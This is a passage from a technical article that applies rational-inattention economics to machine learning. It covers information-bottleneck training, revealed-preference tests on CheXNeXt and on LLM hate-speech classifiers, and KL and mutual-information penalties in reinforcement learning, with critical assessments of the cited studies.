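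Mutual information is still hard to compute, so the training objective replaces both terms with bounds. As *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) shows, the decoder's average logarithmic score gives a lower bound on I(T;Y), since an imperfect decoder can only understate what T reveals. For the cost, the objective uses the average KL divergence between the encoder's bell curve and a reference distribution r:

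average KL(p(t|x) ‖ r) = I(X;T) + KL(p(t) ‖ r)

The last term is never negative, so the network's penalty is at least the Shannon cost. The two are equal when r matches the overall distribution of T, as P(a) does for actions in Matějka and McKay's rule.

The penalty applies separately to each number in T. If the reference curve has mean 0 and spread 1, and the encoder produces that curve for every input, the penalty is zero and the number contains no information about the input. If the encoder instead produces a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1 for some input, the penalty for that input is about 5.5 bits. Training will therefore push a precise number back towards the reference unless it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

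For such networks, the economic model describes the training objective by construction. As in rational inattention, only the scale of the payoff relative to λ matters. But the penalty saves no computation, since the encoder still processes the whole input. After training, λ has no further effect, and the finished network follows a rule learned in advance. (Some reinforcement-learning methods put a similar charge on the information that an agent's actions carry about its situation.)

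*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a tutorial, reports that networks trained with the variational bottleneck generalised better and were more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. A more recent system, *LaME* (2026), turns images and text into vectors for comparison. It passes its intermediate reasoning through a small set of extra tokens and trains them with a bottleneck objective. The *LaME* paper cites several 2025 studies in which such objectives improved systems that combine images and language.

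These gains come with a loss of useful detail. In the example with two facts, a penalty of 0.37 per bit removes the irrelevant fact and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, but a penalty of 0.55 lowers it by eight points. With limited data, the benefit of ignoring noise may outweigh this loss. But the designer has to choose the penalty, λ, in advance, and the same λ applies to details that later turn out to matter.

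The trade-off is visible in images from the β-VAE, a network that Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Its β multiplies the information cost, so it acts like λ and has the opposite effect to β in the bottleneck formula. Raising the β-VAE's β can encourage the network to use separate numbers for separate properties, such as an object's position and size. But the reconstructions become blurrier because the network encodes less fine detail.

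### Useful features and easy ones

Sparse max ranks facts by their value to the decision, and this ranking can be compared with the facts a network learns to use when its training puts no price on information. Suppose the target and two facts each take the value +1 or −1. The first fact agrees with the target 90% of the time and the second 75%. If the payoff is minus half the squared error and each fact is considered alone, their importance Λ is 0.64 and 0.25, respectively. These are also the prices at which the information bottleneck drops each fact. At a price of 0.3, sparse max gives the first fact attention of 0.53 and ignores the second.

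An image classifier may rely on the grass behind a cow instead of the cow's shape, and then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that can produce it. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

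These two properties are hard to separate in natural data, so the study used artificial data that varied them independently. Deep networks relied more on the easily available feature than the statistically best classifier would, whether the inputs were lists of numbers or images. The accompanying theory predicts that a network can even favour the less predictive of two features because it is easier to extract.

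Sparse max can't produce this result with a single price. It could if each feature had its own price, but in the example, the 75% fact would receive more attention than the 90% fact only if the 90% fact's price were more than 2.56 times as high. With freely chosen prices, the model could fit almost any pattern of neglect, so to test it, researchers would need to measure how hard each feature is to extract before looking at which ones the network uses. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes such a measure for realistic datasets, based on how quickly a network would learn to predict the feature.

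A related tendency, simplicity bias, is easier to reconcile with models of costly information. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that either half was enough to identify the label. The networks relied on the digit alone. Their accuracy fell to chance when the digit was scrambled and did not change when the vehicle was. The vehicle adds almost no information once the digit is known, so a decision-maker who had to pay for information would ignore it too. In shortcut learning, by contrast, the neglected feature would have improved the predictions.

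Gradient descent can favour easy features even when training includes no penalty on information. Suppose a simple linear model learns from two uncorrelated features that matter equally, but one is recorded in numbers three times as large. Gradient descent learns that feature's effect nine times as fast, so by the time the model has learned 10% of the smaller feature's effect, it has learned 61% of the larger one's. Scale makes no difference to mutual information or in Gabaix's formula, where tripling the numbers multiplies their variance by nine but divides the square of their effect per unit on the best action by nine.

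In this example, longer training would eventually teach the model both facts in full, whereas a price on information would keep a fact out however long training lasted. But easy features don't always lose their advantage. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes how, in linear networks, the features learned fastest also keep a larger influence after training has converged.

Raising the stakes would help show whether a network neglects a fact because using it is costly or because the network learns it more slowly. In sparse max, multiplying every payoff by ten can make the benefit of using a neglected fact exceed its cost. In the linear example, multiplying the loss by ten only makes each training step ten times as large, so the network still learns the larger fact nine times as fast as the smaller one.

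## Can a trained model's errors be explained by a hidden information cost?

Economists can look for an information cost without examining the network's internals. They change the payoffs, record what the decision-maker does, and check whether any information cost could explain the pattern. This approach, known as revealed preference, needs a record of both the action and the true state in each case, because identifying a mistake requires comparing the two. Caplin and colleagues point out that machine learning suits it well. Engineers routinely test networks on cases with known answers, and they set the loss function themselves, whereas an economist usually has to infer what a person wants.

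### Three conditions on choices

The most basic condition is No Improving Action Switches (NIAS). It holds if a system could not have raised its payoff by replacing one action with another in every case where it chose the first. Suppose a system in the hazard problem proceeded 100 times, and 30 of those cases were hazardous. At L = 2 it earned 70 − 60 = 10, which is more than the 0 it would have earned by stopping in all 100 cases. At L = 3 it earned 70 − 90 = −20, so NIAS fails. The test switches every case together because the analyst can't see what information led to each choice. A system that fails NIAS is misusing its information, regardless of the information cost.

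The other two conditions are about which information the system acquired, and they compare problems with different payoffs. Caplin and colleagues give a small invented example in which engineers train the same design on two loss functions, A and B, producing networks A and B. The table gives each network's average loss under each loss function, after its predictions have been adjusted to suit that function.

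| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function A | 1 | 0 |
| Loss function B | 1 | 0.5 |

Training on A produced a network with a loss of 1, although network B's information would have reduced it to 0. This violates No Improving Switches (NIS), which requires that no network would have done better with another network's information. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* that choices fit some model of capacity-constrained learning exactly when they satisfy NIS. Such models require NIS because, if both ways of learning were available at no cost, training on A should have found the one that was better for A.

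Under costly learning, training on A might not have selected network B's information because it cost too much. To explain the top row, that information must cost at least 1 more than network A's. But training on B selected it even though it lowers the loss there by only 0.5, so it can cost at most 0.5 more. No cost meets both requirements. Equivalently, swapping the two networks would lower their combined loss from 1.5 to 1. No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC) rules out any exchange that lowers the combined loss, whether it involves two networks or a longer chain.

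If network A's loss under B were 2 instead of 1, any extra cost between 1 and 1.5 would explain both rows. NIS would still fail, but NIAC would hold.

In symbols, let G(m,n) be the average loss under loss function m with the information of the network trained on n. The conditions are then

NIS: G(m,m) ≤ G(m,n) for every pair m and n

NIAC: G(A,A) + G(B,B) ≤ G(A,B) + G(B,A), and likewise for longer cycles

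Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that some information cost can explain a set of choices if and only if NIAS and NIAC both hold. NIS implies both conditions, so any system that satisfies NIS also fits costly learning, but a system can fit costly learning without satisfying NIS.

### What a pass means

NIAC can be easy to satisfy. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a correct answer earns r₁ in one problem and a larger reward, r₂, in another. If the system's accuracy is q₁ and q₂, and it passes NIAS, then NIAC reduces to

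(r₂ − r₁)(q₂ − q₁) ≥ 0

In this example, NIAC requires that accuracy not fall when the reward rises. A frozen network that ignores the reward passes because its accuracy is the same in both problems. It also passes NIS, which here requires the two accuracies to be equal. The most informative result is therefore failing NIS but passing NIAC, because it means that incentives changed what the system learned, in a direction that a cost could explain.

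People often produce this combination. In one of Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiments, which *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* reanalyses, subjects were right about 67% of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points and 71% of the time when it earned 40. NIS fails because the higher accuracy would have earned them an average of 0.21 points more in the 5-point problem. In the 40-point problem, they would have lost 1.6 points by being only as accurate as they were in the 5-point one. Both choices can therefore be explained by an extra effort cost of between 0.21 and 1.6 points for the higher accuracy.

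Even this result shows only that some information cost would fit the errors. It doesn't establish whether that cost takes the Shannon form or another, or what it consists of. Anything that makes a system more accurate when rewards are higher will produce the same pattern.

### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

Caplin and colleagues ran these tests on CheXNeXt, a 121-layer image network that detects diseases in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% had a pneumonia label. The researchers treated the labels, which were generated automatically, as correct. The network gave each image a score between 0 and 1, and training minimised a loss of −β log(score) for images with pneumonia and −(1 − β) log(1 − score) for the rest. The class weight β sets how much missed cases matter compared with false alarms.

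The researchers trained the network with β at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, which makes pneumonia cases count about 2, 9 and 99 times as much as other cases. The paper reports 400 runs for each weight in a footnote but mentions 480 models in the appendix. To separate what the network learned from chance variation between runs, the researchers averaged each image's scores across the many runs in which that image was held out for testing.

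NIAS did well. If an image has probability γ of showing pneumonia, the score that minimises the expected loss is

βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ))

At β = 0.99, an image with the average probability of pneumonia, 1.27%, should get a score of 56%. When Caplin and colleagues sorted the images into ten groups by score, the share with pneumonia in each group was close to what this formula implies. The network therefore used its information well under each loss function, although a doctor who read 56% as a probability would be badly misled. Caplin and colleagues think averaging across runs probably helped, because single deep networks are often overconfident, and overconfidence would violate NIAS.

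To test the other two conditions, they calculated the loss of each set of predictions under all three weights, after converting the scores to suit each weight. Differences along a row of the table therefore come from information alone. The table shows losses multiplied by 100.

| Weight used to calculate the loss | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
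| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training at 0.7 gave the lowest loss in every row. Even an engineer who weighted pneumonia at 0.99 would have done slightly better by training at 0.7 and converting the scores afterwards. Caplin and colleagues therefore rejected capacity-constrained learning, with p = 0.001 after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons.

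They did not reject costly learning. The estimates satisfy NIAC if the information learned at β = 0.7 has the highest pseudo-cost and the information learned at 0.99 the lowest. They argue that a low weight on pneumonia means a higher weight on healthy images, which are far more common, so learning is worth more overall. The average weight per image does fall as β rises, from 0.31 at 0.7 to 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. A decision-maker facing a fixed cost of information would acquire the most information at 0.7, where the total stakes are highest.

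### How close the result was

The differences in loss are very small. Using the predictions from training at 0.7 instead of those from training at 0.9 lowers the loss at the 0.9 weight by less than 0.1%. Using them instead of those from training at 0.99 lowers the loss at the 0.99 weight by about 0.4%. A large dataset can make such differences statistically clear, as it did for NIS, but they would hardly matter to a hospital.

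For NIAC, the margin is even smaller. At the 0.9 weight, using the information learned at 0.7 would lower the loss by 2.529 hundred-thousandths. At the 0.7 weight, using the information learned at 0.9 would raise it by 2.548 hundred-thousandths. The extra pseudo-cost of the 0.7 information must therefore lie between those two numbers. The gap between them is 0.019 hundred-thousandths, or about six millionths of the loss. If the estimates had moved by slightly more than that, no cost could have explained them. The range for the difference in pseudo-cost between 0.9 and 0.99 is much wider, from 4.463 to 9.938 hundred-thousandths.

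Caplin and colleagues checked how stable the estimates were with bootstrap samples, which are artificial datasets made by redrawing cases at random from the original. NIAC held exactly in only 53% of them. This is weak evidence that the network behaves as though information were costly. It doesn't reject NIAC, though, because this kind of test rejects a condition only when the data violate it by more than chance would allow.

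They reply that the test could easily have failed. If the same three sets of predictions had come from the three weights in any other order, the estimates would have violated NIAC. This is a fair point about the 0.99 weight, whose place in the order is clear, but a much weaker one about 0.7 and 0.9, because swapping those two would violate NIAC by only the same 0.019 hundred-thousandths. There are only six possible orders, so a random one would pass one time in six. If the data determined the place of 0.99 but the order of the other two were random, about half of the bootstrap samples would pass, which is roughly what happened.

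The rejection of capacity-constrained learning is therefore the firmer finding. Something about training at a high weight made the network learn less than the same design could have, and the cause is still unexplained.

### Where a pseudo-cost could come from

Caplin and colleagues connect pseudo-costs with implicit regularisation. In ordinary regularisation, which is common, engineers add a penalty for complexity to the training loss. Regularisation is implicit when the training method favours simple solutions without this penalty. Suppose a model has two parameters, and every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The result is the same as if the loss had included a tiny penalty for large parameters, but that penalty is only a description of where the method ends up.

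A pseudo-cost is the same kind of description, but applies to information rather than parameter size. It is one possible explanation of why training at 0.99 worked slightly less well, but there are simpler ones.

One is a shortage of examples, since only about 1,400 of the X-rays have a pneumonia label. At β = 0.7 these images carry 3% of the total weight, but at 0.99 they carry 56%, so training depends heavily on a small and possibly unrepresentative group. Capacity-constrained learning assumes the learner picks the best available strategy for the whole population. A network trained on a sample can miss that strategy because the sample differs from the population, even if information is free. If this explains the errors, more pneumonia images should narrow the gap between the columns of the table.

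Another test would be to multiply the whole loss function by ten while keeping β the same. With β at 0.9, the benefit of using the information learned at a β of 0.7 would rise from about 2.5 hundred-thousandths to about 25, far more than its extra pseudo-cost of about 2.5. Under costly learning, the network should therefore learn more. But the researchers trained CheXNeXt with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the gradients ten times as large, and the division cancels this almost exactly. The network would probably learn the same things as before, and if it did, no pseudo-cost could explain its choices across all the loss functions.

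The experiment varied only the training loss, so it doesn't test how a trained network responds to stakes. Someone with a new β can convert the scores using the formula above, but the conversion gives the system no more information about the image.

### When the payoffs are unknown too

In the X-ray study, the loss function was known and only the cost had to be inferred. In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) infer both. They studied 200 image classifiers of five well-known designs, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The main test used 20 networks of the same design, each trained for a different number of passes through the images, from 10 to 200 in steps of 10. They treated each network as a separate decision-maker with its own payoffs,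 and looked for payoffs and costs that would satisfy NIAS and NIAC.

All five designs passed, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy conclude that such networks behave equivalently to rationally inattentive decision-makers. But if the payoffs can be chosen freely, almost any competent classifiers would pass. Suppose one network is right 60% of the time and another 80%, and a correct answer is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The better information is then worth 0.2 to the first network and 0.6 to the second, so any extra cost between those figures explains why only the second acquired it. The same method works for any set of accuracies, provided that when a network gives a label, the true class is that label more often than any other single class. It works equally well whether the networks differ in training time, size or data quality.

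The test has 2,020 adjustable numbers for a group of 20 networks. Each network gets 100 payoffs, one for every combination of true class and label, plus a cost. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that setting every payoff to zero would trivially pass the test, so they report the margin by which the best-fitting payoffs satisfy the conditions. Networks that guess at random score 0 on this scale, so a positive margin is mostly evidence that the networks have learned to classify images.

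They also tried a stricter version, in which all 20 networks have the same payoffs but weigh the cost of information differently. The networks passed again, though the average margin was about a twentieth as large. This version still allows nearly the same trick, which is to assign the more accurate networks a lower weight on cost.

The inferred payoffs don't look like stable properties of the networks either. For a design called VGG16, the inferred value of recognising trucks correctly was about 120 times that of recognising ships, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy interpret as a priority the network places on trucks. When they trained the same design but halved the size of the training steps every 30 passes instead of every 20, the value for ships was 12 times that for trucks. With another schedule, the two were nearly equal. It seems unlikely that these changes in schedule reversed the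 network's priorities.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's predictions are more useful. They trained networks on images with 11 levels of added noise, inferred payoffs and costs from the results, and used these to predict accuracy at levels in between. The average error for any class and network design was at most 5.9 percentage points. A natural benchmark is the average accuracy at the two neighbouring noise levels, which can be calculated without payoffs or costs. The economic model is worth using for prediction only if its error is smaller than the benchmark's.

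Jain and Krishnamurthy applied the same method to an agent built on LLaMA, an open language model. They justify the approach partly by a supposed similarity between self-attention and rational inattention. The agent sorted texts into six levels of hate speech, and they collected 200 pairs, each giving a text's true level and the level the agent chose. The payoffs they inferred were highest for correct or nearly correct answers, and highest of all for recognising the most toxic texts.

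They take this to mean that the agent values identifying the worst cases most. But an agent that was just best at recognising extreme texts could produce the same result, because the method infers what an agent values from what it gets right. The 200 pairs are also spread over 36 combinations of true and chosen level, an average of fewer than six per combination. Jain and Krishnamurthy caution that the inferred payoffs may not be close to the true ones, and mention errors from small samples.

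### A price for reading hate speech

In *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, Zhao and Abdi (2026) avoid the problem of free payoffs by fixing the payoff at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then estimate a Shannon cost λ for four commercial language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. Each model labeled social-media posts as hate speech or not. They increased the share of words with scrambled spelling from none to all in 11 steps, using 400 posts at each step, half of them hateful.

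Scrambling made GPT-5.2 much worse at finding hate speech, but not at recognising harmless posts. On clean text, it labelled 11% of hateful posts as harmless. With every word scrambled, it labelled 79% of hateful posts and 98% of harmless posts as harmless. Its errors therefore leaned towards "not hate speech". A rationally inattentive reader with that default would show the same pattern, but so would a classifier that relies on abusive words and can no longer detect them.

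Zhao and Abdi's model has two stages. First, scrambling hides a post's hatefulness with a probability q that depends on the share of scrambled words. Then the language model labels what remains, following Matějka and McKay's rule. Zhao and Abdi fitted six numbers to the four models' accuracy at all 11 noise levels. Two describe how q rises with scrambling and are the same for all the models. The other four are each model's ratio of payoff to information cost. With the payoff set to 1, these ratios gave information costs from 0.559 for GPT-3.5 to 0.85 for Gemini 2.0.

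They tested NIAS and found no significant violation. Apart from an allowance for hidden hatefulness, NIAS requires only that each label be right more often than wrong. On clean text, about 88% of the posts that GPT-5.2 labelled as hate speech were hateful, so it passed easily. They did not test NIAC, the condition specifically about information costs, on the grounds that it imposes no constraint when only the noise changes. That reasoning fits their model, but it leaves the model's fit to the data as the only evidence for a cost.

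Zhao and Abdi describe the fit as close, but judging by their published numbers, it isn't close for at least one model. Their formula and fitted values predict that GPT-5.2 will be 83% accurate on clean text and 72% accurate with half of the words scrambled. The label frequencies they report put its actual accuracy at 88.5% and 83.5%. With 400 posts, chance alone would rarely produce the gap of nearly 12 points on scrambled text.

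### Cost or accuracy?

Zhao and Abdi argue that λ summarises how a language model reads more concisely than accuracy does. On clean text, however, λ is just another way of writing accuracy. With equally common classes and a payoff of 1, the rule gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/λ))

so each value of λ corresponds to one accuracy. The table shows the accuracy that each cost implies, along with the costs that Zhao and Abdi estimated when they repeated the exercise with 1,000 posts and the same mixture of spelling errors.

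| Model | Cost from 400 posts | Accuracy on clean text implied by that cost | Cost from 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.559 | 86% | 0.461 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.625 | 83% | 0.345 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.68 | 81% | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.85 | 76% | 0.596 |

At any other noise level, a higher λ again means lower accuracy, unless λ is so high that the language model gives every post the same label. Ranking the models by cost therefore adds nothing to ranking them by fitted accuracy. The data also cannot separate a high cost from a low payoff, because only the ratio of cost to payoff affects the labels. Zhao and Abdi set the payoff to 1 because all the models received the same prompt, but they accept that it might differ between companies' models.

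λ could still be useful if it stayed the same when conditions changed, because it would then separate a model's way of reading from the difficulty of the text. Zhao and Abdi report some evidence for this. In the larger sample, they also tried mixtures with more replaced or more reordered letters, and GPT-5.2's cost stayed between 0.345 and 0.399 while the numbers describing the noise changed more. But its cost had been 0.625 in the smaller sample, with the same mixture of errors, and GPT-3.5 had then appeared to be the cheaper reader of the two. A change of sample thus affected the estimate much more than a change in the type of noise.

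The way the posts were grouped may also have affected the estimated costs. When a batch mixed hateful and harmless posts, a language model that found one hateful post became more likely to label the others as hateful. Zhao and Abdi therefore put only posts with the same true label in each batch. This prevents one post from misleading the model about another, but it also means that an easy post can help the model label a harder one correctly. The estimated cost may therefore be lower than if the model had read the posts one at a time.

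Most importantly, Zhao and Abdi varied the noise but offered the same incentive in every prompt. Noise makes any classifier less accurate, with or without an information cost. Rational inattention makes a more distinctive prediction, that an agent will acquire better information when the payoff for correct answers is higher. If GPT-5.2 had an information cost of 0.625, tripling the payoff should raise its accuracy on clean text from 83% to 99%. This prediction can't be derived from an accuracy score alone, so testing it could show whether the fitted cost adds anything useful.

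## Do reinforcement-learning agents with entropy or KL penalties pay for information?

The studies of X-ray and hate-speech classifiers looked for an information cost in systems whose designers had not set one. In reinforcement learning, designers often add a term that resembles one. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, usually with later rewards counting for less. Without the extra term, the best policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

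### Entropy, KL and mutual information

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting randomly. A KL penalty penalizes it for departing from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, and a mutual-information penalty penalizes it for letting its actions depend on the state. A weight, τ or β, sets how much each term counts relative to reward. Q includes the bonuses or penalties from later steps.

| Term in the objective | Best policy, before normalising | Behaviour when the term dominates |
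|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | exp(Q/τ) | Takes every action equally often |
| KL penalty | π_ref · exp(Q/β) | Copies the reference policy |
| Mutual-information penalty | ρ · exp(Q/β) | Ignores the state and does what works best on average |

Here ρ(a) is the agent's own average behaviour across states, like P(a) in Matějka and McKay's rule. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) note in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that economists call the one-step version of this problem rational inattention.

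Suppose an agent approves or refuses requests, half of them valid and half invalid, and a reference policy handles 99% of each kind correctly. The table shows the penalty for three policies under each term, with a weight of 1. For entropy, the penalty is the bonus that a policy loses by not acting at random.

| Policy | Entropy bonus given up | KL from the reference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
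| Always approves | 0.69 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Copies the reference | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

An agent that always approves uses no information about the request, yet it gives up slightly more of the entropy bonus than one that sorts requests carefully. The KL penalty is zero for copying a reference policy that uses the details of every request, and large for both policies that ignore those details. Only mutual information penalizes an agent solely for letting its action depend on the request.

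The entropy penalty is the sum of the mutual information and the KL divergence of ρ from the uniform distribution. When the agent always approves, the mutual information is zero, and the divergence accounts for all of the 0.69.

Over many steps, an agent's actions also affect which states it meets, and therefore its average behaviour. Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid this complication in their mathematical analysis by assuming that the frequency of each state is fixed. They alternate between calculating the average behaviour of the current policy and finding the best policy given that average. They prove that this alternation converges while the estimates of future reward stay fixed, but they have no proof for the whole procedure, which also changes those estimates.

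### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers usually train language models with the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on examples, trained a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted preference minus a KL penalty. The reference model for the penalty is typically a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning.

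If we treat a whole response as one action, the best policy satisfies

log-odds of a response = its log-odds under the reference + A/β

where A is the response's advantage, meaning how much more reward it earns than any alternative (assuming the alternatives all earn the same). Take a response with a reference probability of 0.02 and an advantage of 1. With β = 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and its probability ends at about 0.13. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000 and the probability ends at 0.998. The response becomes as likely as all its alternatives together when β is about 0.26.

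At β = 0.5, the model still gives a worse response 87% of the time, and it picks among the worse responses in the same proportions as the reference did. This resembles prediction 4, that errors lean towards the default, except that the default here is whatever the reference would do with this particular prompt. Suppose the reference gives an allergy warning with probability 0.90 when the prompt mentions an allergy and 0.02 when it doesn't, and the warning's advantage is 1 in both cases. At β = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.985 and 0.13. The odds of a warning differ between the two prompts by a factor of 441 both before and after training, because the penalty preserves the reference's sensitivity to the allergy. Raising β further moves the probabilities back towards 0.90 and 0.02. In rational inattention, raising the cost of information would instead pull the two probabilities together until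 the mention of an allergy made no difference.

A KL penalty therefore discourages the agent from changing which facts it uses, whether the reference model's use of facts is good or bad. It penalizes the agent both for starting to use a fact that the reference model doesn't use and for stopping using one that it does.

A language model could have a true information cost instead. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025), a paper on training from human preferences, proposes a reference distribution over responses that is the same for every prompt and is adjusted during training. The best such reference is the model's average behaviour across prompts, so the penalty becomes the mutual information between prompt and response. This would be an odd thing to penalise in a general assistant. If 1,000 equally common questions each have a different answer, a model that answers them all correctly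 incurs a penalty of 6.9β per question, whereas a KL penalty towards a reference that already gives the correct answers would be zero.

### Agents that pay for using the state

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents with a mutual-information penalty in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares, earning 10 if it reaches the goal and losing 10 if it falls into a hole. In the other, it walks beside a cliff and loses 100 for a wrong step. The state is the agent's square. At every step, training subtracts β · (log π(a|s) − log ρ(a)) from the reward, so the penalty is larger for moves that the agent seldom makes elsewhere.

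As β rose from 0 to 5, the agents' moves depended less on their position, and they earned less reward. Over much of the grid they fell back on their usual moves, but near the holes, the goal and the cliff their moves still depended closely on which square they were in. This matches prediction 1 (higher stakes bring more information use) within a single environment, and it follows from a penalty per unit of information that is the same everywhere.

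Wu and Sims also turn the penalty into predicted reaction times, on the theory that people need longer for actions that depart from their usual ones. They haven't fitted these predictions to human data. The program itself takes no longer to choose such actions, since it looks up the values for each square in a table. The agent also receives its exact position at every step, however large the penalty. The penalty applies to how much its actions depend on that position.

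Designers hope that agents trained this way will cope better with change. Wu and Sims moved the hazards every 100 episodes and found that a higher β reduced the fall in reward after each move. But a higher β also lowered the reward at the end of each block, so the fall may have been smaller because the agents had learned less and had less reward to lose. An agent whose reward drops from 8 to 4 loses more than one whose reward drops from 3 to 2, but it still earns more after the change. At high β, the reward sometimes rose after a move, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents that were still learning slowly when the hazards changed.

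*Robust Predictable Control* (2021) makes a stronger claim. It reports that agents trained to use few bits of information were more robust than agents trained by other methods, and generalised well to new tasks. The explanation is that an agent that discards most of what it observes doesn't depend on quirks of its observations, so it suffers less when some are missing or corrupted. The decision-maker in the hazard problem can't choose its situation, but an agent that acts over time can avoid situations that require close attention. In the paper's driving example, such an agent wouldn't overtake and would leave a longer gap to the car in front.

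A mutual-information penalty can increase reward. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, trained agents on 19 Atari video games. After 50 million steps, the median score of their agent was about 30% higher than that of an agent with an entropy bonus and 50% higher than that of an agent with neither term. When they compared the best version of each agent saved during training, theirs came first in 11 games, but in one game, Alien, it scored less than half as much as the agent with neither term. On simulated robots, Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared a method using the penalty with an otherwise identical one that kept the reference uniform. The penalty helped consistently in the simpler tasks and sometimes in the harder ones.

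The gain seems to come from learning which actions are useful in general. In a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, Grau-Moya and colleagues' agent learned to go right sooner than the other agents. An entropy bonus keeps rewarding an agent for trying every direction equally.

The same default can stop an agent from learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues' agent explores by sampling from ρ, so it rarely explores actions that it rarely takes. They warn that it might never try an action that is useful once but heavily penalised the rest of the time. An observer might then conclude that the agent found the rare case not worth the information cost, when it never learned what the action was worth. In their test, where an action was needed exactly once but carried no such penalty, the agent did about as well as the others.

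### A manager who pays to look

Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, used an agent of this kind to simulate a manager who sets wages and is penalized for attending to what the workers do. To estimate the mutual information between the manager's observations and actions, they trained a separate network to tell real observation-action pairs from randomly shuffled ones. The network can tell them apart more easily when the manager's actions depend more on what it observes.

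In the simplest version, the manager decides how much to pay one worker for each level of output. As the penalty on attention increased, pay depended less on output, and profits fell, though the worker was sometimes better off.

Mu and colleagues also used this version to compare the mutual-information cost directly with an entropy bonus. A manager can always pay nothing regardless of output without using any attention, so its profit should never fall below what that policy earns. Profit fell towards that level as the mutual-information cost rose. With an entropy bonus, profit soon fell below it, because the bonus rewards random pay even when random pay loses money.

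In a more complex version, the manager employs four workers of hidden ability over several rounds. It sees the hours worked and the total output for free, but must pay separate prices to observe each worker's output and effort. The manager learned to acquire the most information about individual output in the first round, and acquired even more in that round when more rounds were to follow. Ability doesn't change, so information acquired early is useful for longer.

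The two kinds of inattention had opposite effects:

- When individual output was expensive to observe, the manager paid workers of different ability more similar wages, and higher ones on average. Profit fell and the average worker gained, although the most able workers lost.
- When effort was expensive to observe, workers tried to pass for more able ones by working harder. Since they all did so, wages hardly changed. The manager got the extra output almost for free, and the workers were worse off.

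A manager that could commit to ignoring effort would therefore earn more, but within any one episode it gains by observing it. The single-decision models in the earlier sections can't produce this result, because nobody in them reacts to what the decision-maker overlooks. The finding depends on how Mu and colleagues set up the workers' preferences and production, and they warn against using it to guide real decisions.

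### People and simulated learners

Cognitive scientists use nearly the same mathematics under the name policy compression. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* explains that a person with limited capacity may be unable to match every state to its best action, and must then use a policy that depends less on the state. The limit is a cap on mutual information, as in Sims's original model, rather than a price per unit.

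Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested this on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. In the first task, one image appeared three times as often as either of the others. Each image had one best key, and the other two were equally bad. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they tended to press the key that was best for the common one. The effect was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one rare image and 0.15 for the other.

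This tendency was stronger when Lai and Gershman varied the actions directly. One key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations. In a third task, when people had one second to respond instead of two, their choices depended less on the image, and they more often pressed the usual key for the one image that needed a different key.

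Simulated learners with a limit on mutual information showed the same preferences. Standard reinforcement learners didn't, even with an added working memory, because they treat equally good or equally bad keys alike. This is better evidence for prediction 4 than a general tendency to err would be, because the experimenters created the default and the mistakes then moved towards it. But a habit of repeating frequent key presses might produce much of the same pattern.

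Lai and Gershman kept the average and maximum rewards equal across the conditions of each task so that motivation wouldn't differ. Their experiments therefore don't show how people respond to larger rewards, so we can't use that response to distinguish a cap on information from a penalty on each unit of it.

### Why designers add these terms, and drop them

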